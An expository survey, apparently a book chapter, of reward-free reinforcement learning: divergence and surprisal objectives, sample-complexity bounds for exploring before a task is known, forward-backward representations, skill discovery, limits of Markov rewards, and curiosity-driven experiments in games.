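A supervisor can add a task reward r(x) by multiplying the target by exp(r(x)), which makes inputs with higher rewards more probable under the target. Suppose a robot chooses at random whether to spend each hour in a dark cupboard, a corridor or an office, and its target gives these places probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring latent variables, the divergence is zero when the robot's shares of time match these probabilities. A reward of 2.3 for being in the office multiplies the office's weight by about ten, from 0.2 to 2. After rescaling, the best shares of time are 18% in the cupboard, 11% in the corridor and 71% in the office.

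If the target consists only of the reward factor, the agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its inputs. Adding the actual distribution of inputs to the target cancels the entropy term and gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that expressive world models could make the reward optional. They argue that an agent settles into a niche, a range of situations that it can predict and keep itself in despite disturbances. An expressive model gives high probability to many different sequences of inputs, so the niche is large. Such a model also increases the mutual information between inputs and latent variables, which makes exploration more effective. The agent should therefore become adaptable without anyone giving it a task.

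The claim is formally correct, because the objective is still complete without the reward factor. The argument also gives a plausible reason to expect such an agent to learn a lot. However, the agent won't necessarily do what a supervisor wants. The robot above spends 20% of its time in the office because of its model's probabilities, whether or not anyone needs it there. If a cleaning robot's model predicts dirty floors as well as clean ones, the target gives it no reason to clean.

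The framework's generality doesn't help here either. Hafner and colleagues point out that the divergence can describe any system that has settled into stable behaviour, by using that behaviour as the target. That would include a robot that endlessly tips out its dust and vacuums it up again. Their paper proposes testing the hypothesis on artificial agents with expressive world models. So far, the paper supports the claim that task rewards may be optional for an agent meant to learn and adapt, but not for one meant to do a particular job.

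### The dark room

An agent that acts to make its inputs predictable might go somewhere dark and quiet and stay there. Critics raised this objection against the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of Hafner's paper. According to the principle, living things persist by keeping their surprisal low over time.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as its sensory input. A dark room has little variety, but an agent whose model gives darkness a probability of 1% receives 6.6 bits of surprisal from each dark observation, so it would leave. Animals that evolved in caves stay because their models give darkness a higher probability.

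Thornton replies that this makes the theory hard to prove wrong. If the theorist can give the agent any model, the claim that the agent minimises surprisal becomes true by definition. If the agent has no substantial model, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it predicts that the agent will sit in the dark. Clark agrees that the principle may be "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits very many ways of life.

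Later defences have kept the same structure. In a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) argues that the objection fails because an organism's model includes its preferences. In the textbook, the model must specify the conditions the organism needs. Lundh also cites Friston's argument that a person who enters a dark room will turn on the light to reduce uncertainty. This argument relies on information gain and needs no preference for light, but it applies only until the person has seen the room.

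Hafner and colleagues offer a different reply. Their agent tries to match the target distribution, while an agent that only minimises surprisal looks for the single most probable input. In the example with three places, the surprisal-minimising robot always chooses the cupboard, and its average surprisal is 1 bit. The matching robot visits all three places, and its average surprisal is 1.49 bits. With a more expressive model, the target would cover more places, giving the robot a larger niche.

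This reply has limits, some of which Hafner and colleagues state. If the environment is deterministic, or equally noisy everywhere, the input entropy is constant and matching reduces to minimising surprisal. If the robot has to choose a place without randomising, its input entropy is zero wherever it goes. The divergence is then 1 bit for the cupboard, 1.74 for the corridor and 2.32 for the office, so it chooses the cupboard. Hafner and colleagues rely on information gain to prevent this, and they think an agent is unlikely to run out of things to learn in a complex environment. That is plausible for the real world, but less so for a small room or a simple simulator.

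Even a robot that can randomise may spend most of its time in the dark cupboard. If its target distribution gave the cupboard a probability of 0.98, the robot would match the target exactly by spending 98% of its time there.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that any state with a high internal reward can become an agent's "dark room", because the agent will try to stay there. This applies to empowerment too. The one-step empowerment agent in the three-by-three grid will try to stay in the centre cell.

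### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge and colleagues later analysed why some objectives make an agent seek information and others don't. They begin with a "desire distribution", written here as q(x), which describes the observations that the agent should obtain. An evidence objective maximises E[log q(x)], the average log probability of the agent's observations under that distribution. A divergence objective minimises KL[p(x) ‖ q(x)], where p(x) is the distribution of observations that the agent expects from its actions. The two differ by an entropy term:

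KL[p(x) ‖ q(x)] = −E[log q(x)] − H[x]

An agent with an evidence objective can concentrate on the most desired outcome, while a divergence objective also rewards it for keeping its future outcomes varied. Millidge and colleagues compared the two numerically, using a desire distribution with two peaks. The evidence objective produced one sharp spike at the higher peak, and the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

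This breadth can reduce reward. Suppose one option gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Millidge and colleagues say a divergence objective would make an agent choose each option in proportion to its chance of giving a reward. That agent would be rewarded only 82% of the time, compared with 90% if it always chose the first option. They expect the extra exploration to be worth more when the environment changes or has hidden structure to discover.

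The link to exploration comes from adding a latent variable z. The entropy of the observations then has two parts:

H[x] = I[x; z] + H[x | z]

The first part is information gain, and the second is the noise that remains even if the agent knows z. A divergence objective rewards both, which weakens the case that it produces useful curiosity. In the two-lamp example, if the desire distribution gives "lit" and "unlit" equal probability, both lamps match it perfectly on the first press. Once the robot knows what the second lamp does, that lamp has a divergence of 1 bit, while the random lamp still has none. The robot would therefore keep pressing the button for the random lamp, from which it learns nothing.

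Millidge and colleagues also place the framework of Hafner and colleagues within this scheme. The joint divergence is the sum of two terms: the divergence between actual and desired observations, and a term for inaccurate beliefs. The second term can't be negative, so an agent that makes the joint divergence small also makes the first term small.

In the version they examine most closely, the target is the agent's world model multiplied by a separate desire distribution. They note that Bayesian inference doesn't include goals, so they add them separately. Hafner and colleagues instead use the world model itself as the preferences. The disagreement matters for the claim that task rewards are optional, because someone has to choose a separate desire distribution, while goals that come from the world model are influenced by whoever designs it.

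### Choosing the target and the model class

A small example shows how much that influence can matter. A robot controls a light switch and observes the light three times. Its designer gives it a model class (the set of models it can learn) with only two models, one in which the light is always off and one in which it is always on. If they are equally likely, the target gives each constant sequence a probability of one half, and the robot can match it by never touching the switch after the first observation. The designer then adds two models in which the light alternates, one starting off and the other starting on, and makes all four equally likely. To match the new target, the robot has to flip the switch at every step in half of its runs.

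The second model class is more expressive and gives the robot a larger niche, as Hafner and colleagues would predict. The designer has also changed what the robot does without writing a reward or mentioning a task. Here, anyone can work out the behaviour from the list of models. With a large neural network, nobody can list all the input sequences it could learn to predict, so a supervisor would find it much harder to tell what behaviour the target favours.

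Designers of working systems make such choices openly. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent whose preferences come from its own world model. With one version of those preferences, the agent would stay wherever it expected the least surprise. The designers avoided this by changing a scaling parameter so that the agent chose actions expected to improve its model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the related theoretical point that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the theorist gives the agent preferences.

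Choosing a target or model class is therefore a form of specification, because it helps determine what the agent will do. It is a poor way to convey what the supervisor wants, though, because a designer can choose a very expressive model without considering the eventual task. The same is true of choosing the horizon and sensors in empowerment. Salge and colleagues call empowerment task-independent but report that choices about how to apply it can affect the result.

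The designer also needs a way to decide which intrinsic reward is best. In the experiment with boxes of food described earlier, Barto and colleagues tested a condition where food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function they found gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, which encouraged it to practise opening boxes before they held any food. Other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating. The researchers could identify the better reward only because they had already decided to judge agents by how much they ate.

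## What theorems say about learning before the task is known

Theorists have worked out how much experience an agent needs during reward-free pretraining, before it knows the task, and how compactly it can store what it has learned. Most of these results concern environments with a finite number of states and actions, and many describe the worst case.

### Exploring first, planning later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes of H steps each and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It is given a reward function that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it must use its records alone to compute an ε-optimal policy, which is one whose expected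 total reward is within ε of the best possible. The records must be good enough to do this for every possible reward function, including one that an adversary designs to exploit their gaps.

The agent explores using rewards it generates itself. For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method then finds policies that reach that state at that step. The agent runs these policies in random order and counts how often each action led from one state to another. The counts give it a model of the environment, which it can use to plan for any reward.

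Some states are almost impossible to reach, so no agent can learn much about them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant if at least one policy reaches it with probability above a small threshold, and their algorithm guarantees good coverage only of significant states. The agent loses little reward by neglecting the others. If no policy has more than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a state, even the maximum reward of 1 on all 20 steps of an episode would add at most 0.00002 to the expected total.

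Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs at most about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, and that every algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε² in the worst case. Other researchers later reduced the upper bound to S²AH³/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can improve on this bound, apart from constants and logarithms, if the transition probabilities can change from step to step. Their proof covers values of ε up to 0.2 or H/48, whichever is smaller.

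If the agent knows the reward from the start, the corresponding figure is SAH³/ε². Take an environment with S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, episodes of H = 20 steps and a permitted error of ε = 0.2. Before constants and logarithms, the two figures are:

- reward revealed later: 100² × 4 × 20³ / 0.2² = 8 billion episodes
- reward known from the start: 100 × 4 × 20³ / 0.2² = 80 million episodes

The extra factor of S reflects the number of states an action can lead to. Jin and colleagues designed an environment in which actions lead to many end states with nearly equal probability. The best action depends on which end states carry a reward. An agent that doesn't know the reward must estimate all of these small probabilities, while an agent that knows it can estimate one number for each action, the average reward that follows. Ridel and Cohen extended this environment by letting the agent wait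 in the starting state while the probabilities change. A reward may then depend on the agent leaving at one particular step, so the agent has to learn the probabilities for every step separately, which adds another factor of H.

Many environments are much easier. In the cleaning robot's room, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, so the robot could learn everything by trying each of its 630 pairs of state and action once. Episode length also matters less when the rules stay the same throughout an episode. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) studies this case with the total reward capped at 1. It gives an algorithm that needs about S²A/ε² episodes, a number that still grows with S² but only logarithmically with H. On that scale, an error of 0.2 out of a possible 20 becomes 0.01 out of 1, so the example above would take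 400 million episodes.

### Narrowing the range of rewards

The agent needs fewer episodes if the supervisor says in advance which rewards are possible. In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward comes from a class whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H. For small enough ε, the agent then needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes, roughly as many as if it had known the reward from the start.

A rough calculation shows why. When an agent estimates the average future reward that follows an action, its chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of trials. To be equally confident about N different rewards at once, it must make the chance of error on each about N times smaller, which takes extra trials in proportion to log N. Zhang and colleagues cite an algorithm whose required number of trials includes this factor. For a thousand possible rewards, the natural logarithm of N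 is 6.9. If each of S = 100 states could carry a reward of either 0 or 1, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and the logarithm would be S × ln 2, or about 69. Preparing for every reward therefore brings back the factor of S.

With known algorithms, at least, this saving appears only at high accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for limited classes needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes. In the example, the second term alone is 32 billion, so the guarantee is weaker than that of an algorithm that prepares for every reward, which needs 8 billion. The second term is the larger one unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.0005 here. Even so, the algorithm is a great improvement on the previous one of this kind, whose second term would be about 8 quintillion.

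### The successor measure

An agent with a good model of its environment still has to plan afresh for each new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to do this work beforehand, so that the agent can produce a policy for a newly revealed reward without further training. Several of its methods rely on the successor measure, which records how much discounted time a policy will spend on each pair of state and action:

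M(s, a, s′, a′) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′)

The sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The agent starts in state s with action a and then follows the policy. For the cleaning robot's tidy policy, the successor measure with γ = 0.9 is:

| State | Action | Successor measure |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left cell, dust on floor | Move right | 1 |
| Top-middle cell, dust on floor | Move right | 0.9 |
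| Top-right cell, dust on floor | Vacuum | 0.81 |
| Top-right cell, dust in bag | Wait | 7.29 |

The Q-value of the policy for any reward r is then a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′, a′) r(s′, a′)

The pickup reward is 1 for vacuuming up the dust, so the return is 0.81. The clean-floor reward is −1 for each of the two moves that leave dust on the floor, so the return is −1 − 0.9 = −1.90. Both figures match the returns calculated earlier. If someone proposed a new reward of 0.1 for each step spent waiting, the robot could calculate its return, 0.73, without moving.

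### From a reward to a policy

The successor measure of one policy shows how good that policy is under any reward, but not which policy would be best. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, solve this with forward-backward representations. Their agent learns a family of policies, each labelled by a task vector z, which is a list of d numbers. It also learns a forward vector F(s, a, z) and a backward vector B(s′, a′), each with d numbers. Training aims to satisfy two conditions for every z:

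- In each state, the policy π_z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.
- The successor measure of π_z equals F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Neither condition contains a reward, so the agent can train on a record of its movements alone.

When someone reveals a reward r, the agent turns it into a task vector by adding up the backward vectors, each weighted by its reward:

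z_r = Σ r(s′, a′) B(s′, a′)

The Q-values of the policy with this label follow from the weighted sum above:

Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z_r) · B(s′, a′) r(s′, a′) = F(s, a, z_r) · z_r

This is the quantity the policy maximises when it chooses an action, so the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value under its own Q-function. Such a policy is optimal by a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, so the agent needs only a single sum to get from a reward to an optimal policy.

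In large environments, the agent estimates z_r by averaging r × B over its recorded data. A person can also build a task vector directly. They use the target's backward vector to send the agent there, and subtract a multiple of the backward vectors for any places it should avoid.

Touati and Ollivier also prove a guarantee for imperfect training. If F · B differs from the true successor measure by at most ε on average, measured relative to how often each pair occurs in the data, then the policy's return falls at most 3ε/(1 − γ) short of optimal for rewards no larger than 1. This bound is 30ε when γ = 0.9 and 300ε when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for tasks with long horizons.

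Touati and Ollivier point out that the method doesn't solve exploration, because the agent can learn only from the data it has. Training also involves tasks of a sort, since the agent draws task vectors at random and learns a policy for each, which amounts to practising on random rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls such methods "pseudo reward-free".

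### How many numbers the agent needs

The derivation above assumes that F and B can reproduce the successor measure exactly. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this takes at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs.

The proof treats the successor measure as a table with one row and one column for each pair. If P is the table of probabilities of going from one pair to the next under the policy, then

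M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Since M has an inverse, all its rows are independent of each other. A product of forward and backward vectors with d numbers each can have at most d independent rows, so d must be at least the number of pairs. For the cleaning robot, that is 630. In an environment with continuous states or actions, it is infinite, so no neural network with finite vectors can represent the successor measure exactly.

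Zheng and colleagues show that with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For the cleaning robot, a reward function consists of 630 numbers, which a task vector with d = 100 has to summarise. At least 530 independent reward functions then produce a task vector of zero, the same vector as a reward that is zero everywhere. For these reward functions, the robot predicts a Q-value of zero for every action, so it can't use the predictions to choose between actions. If the person multiplies one of these rewards by a thousand, the prediction stays at zero and the error becomes a thousand times larger.

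Capping the size of rewards would limit the error, but the robot still couldn't tell what the person wanted. How much this matters depends on whether people ask for such things. Touati and Ollivier had already warned that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and found that about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation. A reward that varies irregularly from cell to cell is harder to summarise than one for reaching a place.

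Adding dimensions can reduce one source of error while increasing another. Di Ventura and colleagues tested three zero-shot methods in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough that they could calculate every error exactly. As they added dimensions, forward-backward representations could describe the successor measure better, but the errors in learning F and B grew. The other two methods had different weaknesses, and all three had similar total errors.

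### A simpler method

Training is also difficult because F and the policies depend on each other. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually prove that an algorithm settles on an answer by showing that each update shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor. Zheng and colleagues proved that forward-backward updates lack this property, but whether they settle anyway remains an open question. In a test with three states and three actions, the method still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps, including an error of 0.04 in the successor measure relative to the data distribution.

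Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, represents only the policy that collected the data. That policy never changes, so the circular dependency disappears. In the same three-state test, all the errors fell to one ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps, although this method had an easier target to learn. When someone reveals a reward, the agent picks the action that would be best if it followed the data-collecting policy from then on.

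An agent that assumes it will keep following its old policy can miss plans that require several changes at once. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind two doors, one after the other, a reward of 0.1 lies nearby, and γ = 0.9. If the old policy went on through the second door only 1% of the time, the first door appears to be worth about 0.009, so the agent takes the nearby reward, even though going through both doors is worth 0.9. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal in such cases, and Di Ventura and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to be optimal.

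It still did well in practice. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten sets of simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot move or a robot arm handle a cube, and report an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance. Their results table gives a larger figure, 1.4 times the original method's score, which matches the average of the ten ratios in the table.

The averages combine very different results. On the four-legged robot, the score rose from 246 to 645, but it fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker and from 16 to 11 in one of the mazes. Compared with six other methods, the new method was best or close to best on five of the ten sets. On the cube task without images, it scored 3, against 30 for the best competitor. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly when the reward is zero everywhere except at a single goal. A method with a clearer theory can evidently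 do better on average, but these results don't show that one representation works for every reward.

### The geometry of skills

An agent can also prepare for unknown rewards through skill discovery, in which it learns a limited set of policies, called skills. It later picks one or uses them as a starting point for more training. Many methods choose the skills to maximise the mutual information between the skill in use and the states the agent visits, so that the skill can be inferred from the states.

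Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked which skills this objective produces. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of discounted time it spends in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is a weighted sum of its coordinates. For any such reward, a policy at one of the corners therefore achieves the highest return, and every corner is best for some reward.

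Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills lie at corners, so each skill is the best policy for at least one reward. However, the skills usually leave out most of the corners. Every skill the method uses must be equally far, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, from the average of all the skills. Except in special cases where many corners are equally far away, at most S skills can meet this requirement, where S is the number of states. The polytope can have as many as A^S corners. For the cleaning robot, this means at most 90 skills, compared with an upper limit of about 10⁷⁶ corners.

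A small example shows how skill discovery can miss a useful policy. At the start of each run, an agent presses one of three buttons, which determines its chances of spending the rest of the run in each of three rooms:

| Button | Kitchen | Office | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses red and green equally often and never uses blue. The average of red's and green's outcome probabilities is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Red and green are each 0.45 bits from this average, while blue is only 0.06 bits from it, so adding blue would make the skills harder to tell apart. Yet blue is the best button for getting the agent to the storeroom, because it works 20% of the time, twice as often as red or green.

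The skills are better as a starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that begins with some distribution over states and then adapts to a reward that an adversary has chosen. They add the agent's regret, or how far its return falls short of the best possible, to the divergence between its new distribution and its starting one. They prove that starting from the average of the skills minimizes the worst-case value of this sum. In the example, every button is within 0.45 bits of the average, while an agent that began with the red button would be 2.1 bits away from the green one.

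The theorem assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly. A real agent can only change the parameters of its policy, and has to explore to find out how those changes affect which states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call the model "somewhat unrealistic". The result also concerns the worst possible reward. A supervisor who expects to ask for ordinary household tasks has little reason to prepare for a reward chosen by an adversary, and might do better with a starting point suited to those tasks.

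### Choosing which tasks to expect

Researchers usually test zero-shot methods by averaging performance over a set of tasks. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, asks what an agent should learn to maximize that average. With unlimited memory, it could store the best policy for every reward. If the task vector has limited size, some different rewards must share the same vector, and the agent follows the same policy for all of them. Which rewards should share a vector depends on how likely each one is, so the answer requires a prior over tasks, a probability distribution over the rewards that people might reveal.

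Ollivier proves that the best policy for a label is the optimal policy for the average of the rewards that share it. Suppose one person gives the cleaning robot a reward of 1 for vacuuming, while another, who is trying to sleep, gives it −2. If both rewards have the same label and 70% of the tasks come from the first person, the average reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the robot vacuums. If only 60% come from the first person, the average is −0.2, so it doesn't vacuum. The robot doesn't compromise between the two people or consider how far their wishes differ.

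Ollivier considers several priors that assume little about the task:

| Prior | Rewards it expects |
|---|---|
| White noise | An independent random reward in every state |
| Dirichlet | Similar rewards in states that follow one another |
| Goal-reaching | A reward in one randomly chosen state |
| Scattered | Positive or negative rewards in several random states |

He shows how to train an agent directly for each of these, or for a mixture. He also finds that successor features, an established family of methods, implicitly assume a white-noise prior. This would be a strange prior for what people want from a cleaning robot, since it makes the reward for dust in one cell independent of the reward for dust in the next.

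Ollivier thinks a mixture of such priors has the best chance of covering the tasks people will set. He also argues that an agent can learn useful representations without detailed knowledge of those tasks, because the structure of the environment contains much of what it needs. That seems right for general skills such as moving around. But the prior still determines which requests the agent will confuse with each other, and the agent can't learn which prior to use from its own experience, because reward-free data contain no information about what people want.

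### Tasks that no reward can express

All these methods assume that the supervisor can eventually state the task as a reward function. But in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. They found examples for each of three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

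*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* describes an environment with two states and two actions, in which the supervisor will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two states. There are two such policies. If both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. A policy that takes the same action in both states is then optimal too, although the supervisor wanted to rule it out.

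Another example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must never change direction. If the state contains only the robot's position, the reward can't depend on which way the robot was going before. Adding its last direction to the state would let the reward penalise turns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise notes that these limits apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks, and derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express them.

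Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Random sets probably differ from the tasks people care about, so the results don't show how often a designer would meet the problem. The researchers give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete description of the environment and the task, which designers of real systems rarely have.

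These limits show that even a perfect reward writer could not express some instructions as a Markov reward. Revealing the reward after training doesn't help with those instructions. A forward-backward agent, for example, computes its task vector from a Markov reward, so it could not cover all tasks even if it represented every such reward perfectly. The limits don't explain why so many practitioners wrote bad rewards for the game Hungry-Thirsty, because that game has an exact reward made of four simple numbers.

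## Experiments in simulated worlds and games

Most of the theorems describe small environments or the worst case. Experiments show what agents learn in larger simulated worlds, from video games to walking robots. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers train an agent without a task reward and then use a task reward to measure what it has learned.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

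Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, taught simulated robots sets of skills with an algorithm they called DIAYN, after the title. It works like this:

1. The program picks one of N skills at random and keeps it for the whole episode. At first a skill, z, is only a label that the policy receives along with the state.
2. The agent acts.
3. After each step, a classifier looks at the state and estimates the probability q(z | s) that each skill is the one in use.
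4. The agent receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where z is the skill actually in use and p(z) = 1/N.
5. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward and the classifier to guess better.

With 50 skills and natural logarithms, the reward is 0 if the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1/50, 3.2 if the probability is 1/2, and 3.9 if it is 1. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. The agent also gets a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if it stays far from the states that other skills visit, so the bonus encourages skills to visit states that are further apart.

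In an earlier method, the agent learned how often to practise each skill as well as the skills themselves, and it soon practised only a few. When Eysenbach and colleagues let their own agent do this, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold, so their method, DIAYN, gives every skill the same chance of being practised.

After training, the researchers scored each skill on the usual task reward for five standard problems:

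| Problem | What the skills did | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Several balanced it, in different places | Solved |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | Several reached the top, by different routes | Solved |
| Hopper (one leg) | Hopped, stood, dived, fell over | At least 1,000 for some; ordinary training gets 1,000–3,000 |
| Half cheetah (two legs) | Ran both ways, flipped, fell over | High for many; ordinary training gets 1,000–5,000 |
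| Ant (four legs) | Walked in curves, jumped | None above 1,000; ordinary training gets 700–2,000 |

The ant's score is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark rewards the ant for surviving and penalizes it for moving, so an untrained ant that does nothing also scores close to 1,000. The ant had learned to walk in many directions, but none of its skills made it run straight ahead, which the benchmark also rewards. This fits the later theorem that skill discovery leaves out most of the policies that could be best for some reward.

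Even when one of the skills solved the problem, the agent could not identify which one, so the researchers scored all the skills with the task reward to find it. Picking one of 50 skills gives the agent at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits of information about what a person wants, far less than a full reward function contains. This method works only if one of the 50 skills is good enough.

Eysenbach and colleagues also combined the skills by training a second policy, with a task reward, to choose which skill to run next. This policy learned to get the half cheetah over hurdles and to walk the ant through waypoints in a set order, and it outperformed three methods that learned without such skills. The ant did even better when the researchers had given the classifier only the position of the ant's centre of mass during skill discovery. They added no reward by doing this, but they did give the agent the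 information that position matters.

### Curiosity and the ends of episodes

For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agent turns each image into a list of features and predicts the features of the next image, and its reward is the squared error of that prediction.

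Performance depended on which features the agents predicted. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. Agents did much better with features from a fixed neural network with random weights, and outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games. They did so in 75% of the games with features learned by guessing which action came between two images, a task that favours information about things the agent can control.

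Beating random play is a low standard, but some agents trained without a game's points scored nearly as high as agents trained on them. In Super Mario Bros., one agent got through 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

Burda and colleagues explain these results partly by how people design games. In the games that went well, the designers had already arranged for progress to bring something new. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. The agent could do worse than random play where novelty and points were only weakly related or where it explored poorly, as in Atlantis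 and Ice Hockey.

The end of an episode can also give an agent information about the task. In many games, an episode ends when the player dies. If the agent treats death as the end of all reward, any reward that is always positive teaches it to stay alive. For example, an agent that expects a curiosity reward of 0.1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, would lose a return of 10 by dying. Burda and colleagues point out that a constant reward of +1 for each step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, even though this reward doesn't depend on bricks or points.

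"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (Burda et al., 2018) rewarded game-playing agents only for encountering what they predicted poorly. It also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so death just returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for curiosity than those of earlier experiments that kept the signal.

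The same issue affects the DIAYN results. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, and the DIAYN reward is positive whenever the classifier does better than chance, so a skill can earn more by staying upright. Eysenbach and colleagues include the term −log p(z) partly to encourage agents to stay alive. They note that designers can remove it for problems like the car on the hill, where a good agent ends the episode quickly. A designer who removes it is using knowledge of the task, even though training doesn't use the task reward.

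### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps getting reward for watching random events, as in the earlier example of the random lamp. Burda and colleagues did not see this in the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

One experiment used a maze of nine rooms with a reward of +1 for reaching the last room. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. A second version of the maze added a television and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. The experiment shows that random events can distract a curious agent from a task. It doesn't show how long an agent with only a curiosity reward would have kept watching the television, because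 these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy, rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error, to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In a later remedy, random network distillation (RND), the agent predicts the output of a fixed random network for its current state instead of predicting what happens next. The error falls as the state becomes familiar.

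*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests such rules in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells are predictable, and the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, two of Schmidhuber's 1991 rules left the agent's world model with average errors of 7.11 and 2.94 on the predictable half. Guessing one half for every random bit gives an error of about 7.07, so the agent with the worse rule had apparently learned almost nothing about the predictable cells.

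### Goals that agents set for themselves

An agent can also practise reaching goals that it picks from its own experience, but it then needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because the current image and the goal image may match everywhere except in the detail that matters.

In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018), the agent learns this judgement. The system draws a goal image from past observations and gives the agent a fixed number of steps to reproduce it. A second network is trained to identify the goal among a set of decoys, given the final state. This training produces a measure of similarity between states, and the agent's reward is the similarity between its final state and the goal. Because the agent can indicate the goal only through things it controls,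 the measure comes to emphasise those things and ignore the rest.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned to put its submarine where the goal image showed it and ignored the fish, which it couldn't control. It reached a large fraction of its goals in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, where the three alternative similarity measures, including pixel distance, did not produce reliable control. It also beat the alternatives on several simulated robot tasks, but not all. No method made real progress with a robot arm that had to handle objects.

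People may care about things that are hard for an agent to control. In an experiment with a pole on a cart, the agent learned to match the cart's position in the goal image but not the pole's angle, so it would have failed someone who wanted the pole upright.

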